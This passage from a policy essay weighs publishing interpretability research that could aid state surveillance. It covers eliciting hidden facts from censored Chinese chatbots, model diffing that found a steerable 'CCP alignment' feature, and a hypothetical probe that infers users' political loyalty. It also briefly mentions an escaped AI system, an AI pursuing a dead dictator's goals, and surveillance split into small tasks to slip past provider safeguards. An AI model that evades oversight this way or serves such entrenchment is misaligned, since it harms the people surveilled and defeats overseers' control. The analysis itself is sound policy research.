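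Openness can also help people accused on the basis of a machine's output. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, and how often it is wrong. The older test came from Frye v. United States, a 1923 case in which a court excluded the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. A defence lawyer could use Loconte and colleagues' review to question an AI lie detector without seeing its code.

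*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 preprint by Barez, Friend and colleagues, calls for interpretability that gives courts and campaigners more of this kind of leverage. Its examples include SyRI, a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud, and Quiet Skies, an American programme that scored air travellers. Legislators learned of such systems only after leaks, and discriminatory features went unnoticed for years. The preprint argues that even imperfect tools can create "evidentiary doubt in court", but it gives no example of a defendant who has used interpretability to defeat a lie detector.

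Authoritarian governments already have a "power surplus" in data and resources, so Barez and colleagues think that small improvements in citizens' defences matter. GCHQ's early discovery of public-key cryptography shows how far ahead a state can be. Commey considers what follows if a hostile state already has an equivalent of a model that a company is thinking of withholding. Withholding it doesn't weaken the state, but does deprive defenders. Release is then better when

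b + h − m > ρ·I

where b is the change in general benefits per year, h is the harm that defenders can now prevent, m is the extra misuse by other people, I is the one-time cost of being unable to take the release back, and ρ is the rate at which the future counts for less. For a paper on surveillance, h could be close to zero, because the public may have no defence to build. The case for openness would then rest on b, which includes better checks on AI safety.

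### What outsiders found in censored models

The best recent evidence that openness helps against a state comes from tests of Chinese chatbots. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* asked two of Alibaba's Qwen models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts that they had extracted from an American model's answers and verified with another model.

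The researchers asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The smaller Qwen model recovered 26% of the facts. After further training on honest answers about subjects unrelated to the censored ones, it recovered 73%, so it must already have had the information.

Methods that needed fewer resources also worked, including on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. One was to first show the model 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. To detect false answers, the researchers asked the censored model to judge its own answer as though another model had written it, and its judgments were nearly as good as an uncensored model's. A deception probe did about as well on the smaller Qwen model but worse on the larger one. None of the methods removed every falsehood. The researchers also favoured questions that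 the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the figures don't apply to subjects that a model always refuses to discuss.

All these tests require someone to guess what a model might be hiding. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe a tool that compares two models without a list of subjects. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which describes activations using a few recurring patterns. Their version reads the activations of models A and B on the same text and sorts the patterns into three groups: those for A alone, those for B alone, and those they share. Training reduces

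‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

where x_A is A's list of activations and x̂_A is the tool's reconstruction of it. The reconstruction for A can use only A's own patterns and the shared ones, and likewise for B. A pattern that helps to describe only one model therefore tends to end up in that model's group.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compared a Qwen model with Meta's Llama and found a pattern in Qwen labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing the pattern made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Amplifying it made Qwen write propaganda. The same change had almost no effect on Llama across 30 test prompts. Llama had its own pattern for "American exceptionalism", and amplifying that made it assert American superiority. The Chinese pattern appeared in all five runs of the tool and the American one in four.

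The tool is less automatic than it may sound. Most of the differences it flags are meaningless, and earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political ones. It also can't show whether a developer created a pattern on purpose. A censor could use the discovery to make a model produce more propaganda, although a government that can give orders to the developer has simpler ways to do that.

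Some tests require only asking a model questions and reading its answers. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that when users ask about human rights or ethnic minorities in another country, some Chinese models recite China's official positions instead, sometimes without mentioning the other country. American models need testing too. Osmonbekov's *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

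### The case for restraint

Someone who favours restraint can accept that the strongest intelligence agencies will gain nothing from a paper and still worry about the many police forces and small contractors that could use a published method but not develop one. They may have messages to analyse and a motive to do it. Finished code would let even less capable forces use the method.

A paper can also become dangerous through later work. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a whole strand of research, such as lie-detecting AI, rather than the weaknesses of one model. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that users had too little control over its text for it to be useful for propaganda. Grover and another model soon began to reduce that problem by letting users specify details such as a title. Deception probes may improve in the same way. Researchers have already built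 one that no longer confuses lying with breaking rules, and each such repair removes a reason for the police to reject the technology.

A release also can't be undone, as the withdrawn face datasets showed, and the government that eventually uses published research may be very different from the one in power when it came out.

The gravest argument is that alignment research itself could help a dictatorship endure. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has examined the risk of "stable totalitarianism", a regime that lasts for millennia or even forever. Past totalitarian regimes fell to foreign enemies, internal resistance or the problem of succession. Advanced AI could help a ruler with all three. An AI system might even continue to pursue a dead dictator's goals, using error correction to keep those goals from changing. A dictator would need AI that reliably does what its controller intends,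 which alignment researchers are trying to make possible.

80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. It gives a dictator who tries to entrench a regime this way a 5% chance of success if the technology allows it. These numbers are little more than guesses, but even a small chance matters because the harm would be so great and last so long.

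The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even work intended to defend against AI-enabled threats can speed up attacks, and that how to tilt the balance towards safety remains an open question.

### Testing the arguments against each other

Fear of an entrenched regime is a poor reason to keep alignment research secret. A company or government that develops a reliable way to control powerful AI and doesn't publish it still has the method, while its rivals and critics may not. That could make a takeover easier. The fear is a better reason to limit who can command the most powerful systems. It also has to be weighed against the danger that nobody can control those systems, which would grow if alignment researchers stopped sharing their work.

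Secrecy is also weak protection against a government with power over the researchers. Xerox sent Merkle's paper to the NSA, then withheld it from the public at the agency's request. A company that develops a good method for profiling its users and keeps it secret may still have to give police the results under a court order. If a method is mainly useful for surveillance, a team that wants to keep it from the state would do better not to develop it.

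The case for openness also assumes that people can act on what they learn. A defendant can use published error rates if the judge is independent and the prosecution must disclose that it used a lie detector. A Uyghur detained by police in Xinjiang because of a computer's flag has neither protection. Ball and Hackemann concede that even complete information about a model's bias does little good if users have no alternative, and that the debate has no answer yet for cases where the state is the malicious actor. Someone in Berlin who reads about Qwen's censorship can switch to another chatbot, but someone in Beijing has fewer choices because China blocks the Western ones.

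Barez and colleagues also accept that a determined government can outlaw protective tools or ignore audit evidence. People elsewhere can still act on that evidence. A foreign company can stop buying a biased model, and exiles can learn which of their posts to keep private. These benefits mostly reach people the state doesn't control.

Openness tends to protect people best where they already have courts, a free press and a choice of products. The most worrying readers are security services in countries without those protections, with enough engineers to apply the research but too few to have done it themselves. Publishing a paper helps the police in those countries and brings their citizens little benefit.

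The type of research also matters. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that interpretability tends to favour defenders, meaning people trying to keep AI systems safe, not citizens facing a state. His comparison with biosecurity is still useful here. Making a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine creates a definite threat and only a possible defence, while better ventilation protects people from many viruses without creating a new one.

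Building a more accurate detector of hidden feelings to warn the public adds to the danger. A paper that makes a lie detector more accurate could also make it harder to keep out of court. Encrypting messages and deleting old chat logs carry less risk, and they protect people even from methods that nobody has invented yet. Tests that measure how often existing lie detectors fail, or reveal what a chatbot conceals, also carry less risk, although developers can use the results to see what to fix.

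## Partial publication and limits on use

A team that has built a method with a surveillance use can release only part of the work, delay its release, or share it with fewer people. Governments and companies can also allow publication but restrict how people use the method.

### Five ways to hold back a loyalty probe

In an invented example, a university team wants to know whether a chatbot answers supporters and opponents of the government differently. Two thousand volunteers share their chat histories and tell the team in confidence which side they support. The team trains a probe on an open-weight model's activations to infer a user's loyalty from the text. At the chosen threshold, the probe flags 70% of the opponents and 20% of the supporters.

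If the team releases the paper, the code, the trained probe and the labelled chats, a police force with chat logs could download the same model and start running the probe on them the same day. The team has five alternatives to releasing everything.

| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the findings, but not the trained probe or the chats | Immediate use by people with few skills | Outsiders can't fully check the result | The team and its ethics board |
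| Publish the method with its failure rates and defences | Blind trust in the scores | Extra work, and engineers learn what to fix | The team, perhaps under pressure from reviewers |
| Delay | Use of the paper during the delay | Slower research and the risk that a rival publishes first | The team or its employer |
| Share with vetted researchers | Casual access | Most potential critics never see the work | Whoever controls the list |
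| Withhold everything | Copying from the paper | The public learns nothing | The team, its employer or its funder |

Withholding the trained probe achieves little by itself, because anyone with labelled chats can train a new one in minutes. Withholding the chats matters more, because police would struggle to collect their own when few opponents of a repressive government will identify themselves. But a police force may not need chats from two thousand people. Tyagi and Heimersheim's work on probes with ten or fewer positive examples suggests that the chats of a few known dissidents might be enough, if loyalty is as easy to detect as spam. The team could let outsiders check the result without giving them the chats by running their detectors on the data and sending back only the scores.

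Publishing the failure rates would show officials how many supporters the probe wrongly flags. Among 10,000 users, including 500 opponents, it would flag 350 opponents and 1,900 supporters. The team could also test a defence, such as having another model reword each message before the user sends it. However, a security service could keep training new probes on reworded messages in private until one worked.

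A delay is useful only if someone acts during it. Take a police force that would need two years on average to get the method without the paper. On the constant-rate assumption in Commey's model, the chance that it does so during a six-month delay is

1 − e^(−0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 22%

The delay would therefore probably hold this force back for the full six months, but then it could read the published paper. If the team used those months to persuade chatbot companies to delete old conversations, the protection would continue after publication.

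Sharing only with vetted researchers allows some outside checking, but each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If 30 people receive the probe and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Vetting may also favor a government laboratory over an exiled journalist who needs to know how the police find people, because the laboratory looks more respectable on an application form.

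If the team withholds everything, it still has a working probe that its own government might demand, and the public gets no answer to the original question about the chatbot. The team could have avoided much of this trouble by inventing users who state their politics openly and comparing the chatbot's answers to them. That would test the chatbot for bias without teaching anyone to infer a real person's loyalty.

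### The 2023 proposal for private circulation

Alignment researchers have debated private circulation before, out of concern about speeding up AI progress rather than aiding surveillance. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and LawrenceC proposed "differential publishing" for research that tries to explain how neural networks work internally. Work that could greatly speed up AI progress would go first to a few trusted people and organisations, while work with little such potential would go to everyone. They described ways to reach increasingly wide audiences, from private documents to forums popular with alignment researchers, then preprints and conferences.

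They were worried that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. They knew of two papers on improving AI whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's interpretability work had been a core motivation. They did not address surveillance in their argument. They singled out probing as seemingly less risky because it doesn't usually lead to better AI designs. Under their proposal, researchers could have submitted the loyalty probe directly to a conference.

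Mckernon's *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), written for the group Convergence Analysis, also recommends sharing some results only with selected people. It considers research on an AI system's values much safer than research on its plans, because insight into plans could help improve the system's planning. That ranking isn't reassuring about surveillance, because a political police force would want a method for reading values if it worked on people.

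The researchers whom Hobbhahn and LawrenceC consulted disagreed about secrecy. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results internally but not with outsiders. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy and thought the choice of research mattered more than the rules for publishing it. Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Casper's advice fits the loyalty probe well, since the team had a safer way to answer its question.

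In 2025 and 2026, laboratories and institutes published many interpretability methods quite fully, including Apollo Research's deception probes and Anthropic's method for describing activations in words. But Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and Bollinger and colleagues withheld their most detailed indicators for detecting an escaped AI system. These restrictions are little help in deciding how to handle a probe for people's political views, and no common rule for such probes has emerged.

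### Impact statements

Conferences can ask researchers to consider harmful uses in an impact statement, a short section on how the work might affect society. NeurIPS required one with every paper in 2020. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of the papers, and 25% of those on theory, effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement was "not applicable".

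The statements used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, an average of 4.6 times per statement against 3.6, though counting synonyms is a crude measure of attitudes. "Surveillance" appeared only 79 times in all the statements, so at most about 4% of them used it. Computer vision papers had the most obvious reason to discuss surveillance, but their statements were of about average length.

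Ball and Hackemann summarise the study as showing that most authors engaged superficially. Ashurst and colleagues are milder. They found many brief statements and some that ignored harm, but also some thoughtful ones. They thought one year with little official guidance was too short a trial to judge the idea. They also cite a survey in which just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined hundreds of the same statements by theme, and Ashurst and colleagues report that privacy came up in 19% of that sample.

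NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Other conferences adopted the idea, sometimes in a weaker form. One example is the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, whose papers Kalluri and colleagues traced to surveillance patents. According to *Atomist or Holist* (2022), it "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work.

In 2026, ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, still required a statement on a paper's potential consequences. But authors could use a stock text if their paper had only the well-established effects of advancing the field. The text reads, in part, that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Ball and Hackemann object that this option discourages critical reflection. They also cite interviews in which computer scientists agreed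 that they should consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, partly because academic culture rewards speed.

The stock text is reasonable for a proof about optimisation, where a longer statement would be padding. But authors decide for themselves whether their paper is ordinary, so the team with the loyalty probe could describe it as one more text classifier and paste in the stock text.

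A reviewer who disagreed could send the paper to an ethics committee. The committee can only comment, but the conference's chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. By then the method may already be public, because ICML lets authors post papers online before and during review. ICML also exempts position papers from the impact statement requirement, so Ball and Hackemann didn't need one for their warning. A funder or university that asked the same questions before the research began would have a better chance of changing it.

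### Export rules and published research

Limits on use leave the paper published but restrict who can supply or run the technology. Since 2019, the United States has required a licence to supply American technology to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and Megvii, because of their role in the repression of Uyghurs. A company that built the loyalty probe into a product could not sell it to them without a licence.

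But Megvii's engineers can read the paper. The US Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain and share freely, with exceptions such as some encryption software. They also exempt the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation similarly exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research from its controls on listed technology.

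The exemptions let scientists publish without a government's permission, which is important given the NSA's past disputes with cryptographers. But they can also favour full publication over partial release. If the team posts its trained probe publicly, it generally needs no licence. Sending the probe privately to a trusted colleague abroad is an export, which may need a licence depending on the technology, the country and the recipient. A simple text classifier would rarely need one, but a cautious university lawyer might still find full publication easier to approve than release to a vetted group.

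The EU rules also depend on purpose. Even if a surveillance tool isn't on the control list, an exporter needs a licence once the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Like the revised Wassenaar text, this approach suits probes better than a list of techniques would. But it restricts sales abroad and doesn't apply to a government that builds the tool at home.

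### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions. An employer can't use a camera to check whether staff look enthusiastic, and a school can't score pupils' boredom from their faces. The ban exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons, such as therapy.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. The ban doesn't cover software that infers anger from the words of an email. It also doesn't cover a probe like philosophybear's, which detects feelings from a transcript, even if an employer runs it on staff messages.

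The loyalty probe falls outside the Act's ban for the same reason. The ban on inferring sexual orientation from biometric data also covers political opinions, so a company may not infer party loyalty from a person's face, but the ban doesn't apply to inferring it from chats. EU data protection law gives political opinions special protection in any format, so the company would still need a legal basis such as the user's explicit consent, which is a real obstacle for an employer or an advertiser.

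The AI Act is less of an obstacle for the state. Its ban on inferring emotions covers workplaces and education, so it doesn't apply to police interviews or border crossings. The Act lets police and immigration authorities use lie detectors, which it classes as high-risk, if the systems meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency could therefore run the loyalty probe without breaking the Act, though national law might forbid it.

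The Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't stop the team from building the probe or publishing the paper. ICML's 2025 ethics guidance lists the Act among the laws authors may need to comply with, but complying requires very little for this kind of work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also set limits by contract. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept those two prohibitions but dropped most of its other restrictions.

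According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

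Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports the Pentagon's position that the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a stronger case for the government by arguing that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. A military can reasonably refuse to buy on those terms, but that doesn't justify stopping contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

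Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the law on supply chain risks. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, with one official writing "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

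On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

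Even the August ruling gives contractual restrictions only limited protection. *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), by EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, notes that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A company can therefore win in court and keep its limits while a competitor does the surveillance.

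### When the state is the user

The limit in Anthropic's contract would have been hard to enforce even without the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see them, and the software couldn't block anything. The company might therefore never have found out if an analyst had used Claude to sort a million Americans by loyalty.

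OpenAI, which also made a deal with the Pentagon, hopes to do better with technical safeguards. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, describes an understanding that the military will not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, including with commercially available personal data. OpenAI can build in its own safeguards and station its engineers with the customer. Barak argues that the safeguards don't have to be perfect, because anyone monitoring a whole population would have to get around them repeatedly without being detected.

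That is a fair point about crude misuse, but commenters on Barak's post reply that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis when a model sees only one small task at a time. A request to summarise a stranger's messages might come from a fraud investigator or someone compiling a list of dissidents. The pattern might be visible across many requests, but OpenAI may be unable to look for it on a classified system that keeps no records for the company. The commenters also cite a procurement lawyer who says a contractor usually can't end a government contract just because the government has broken it.

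Neither company's terms apply to an agency that uses its own computers to run the loyalty probe on an open-weight model. The model's licence could ban surveillance, but the ban would also be hard to enforce.

EFF therefore wants Congress to protect privacy by law, so that Americans don't depend on negotiations between the military and a few executives. A law could bind the agencies whichever model they use. It would help little in a country where the security services answer to no court, and even in a democracy secrecy can stop people from enforcing it. In 2015 a US appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records went beyond what Congress had authorised. Edward Snowden had leaked a secret court order two years earlier, and without it the people who sued could not have shown that the NSA had collected their records.
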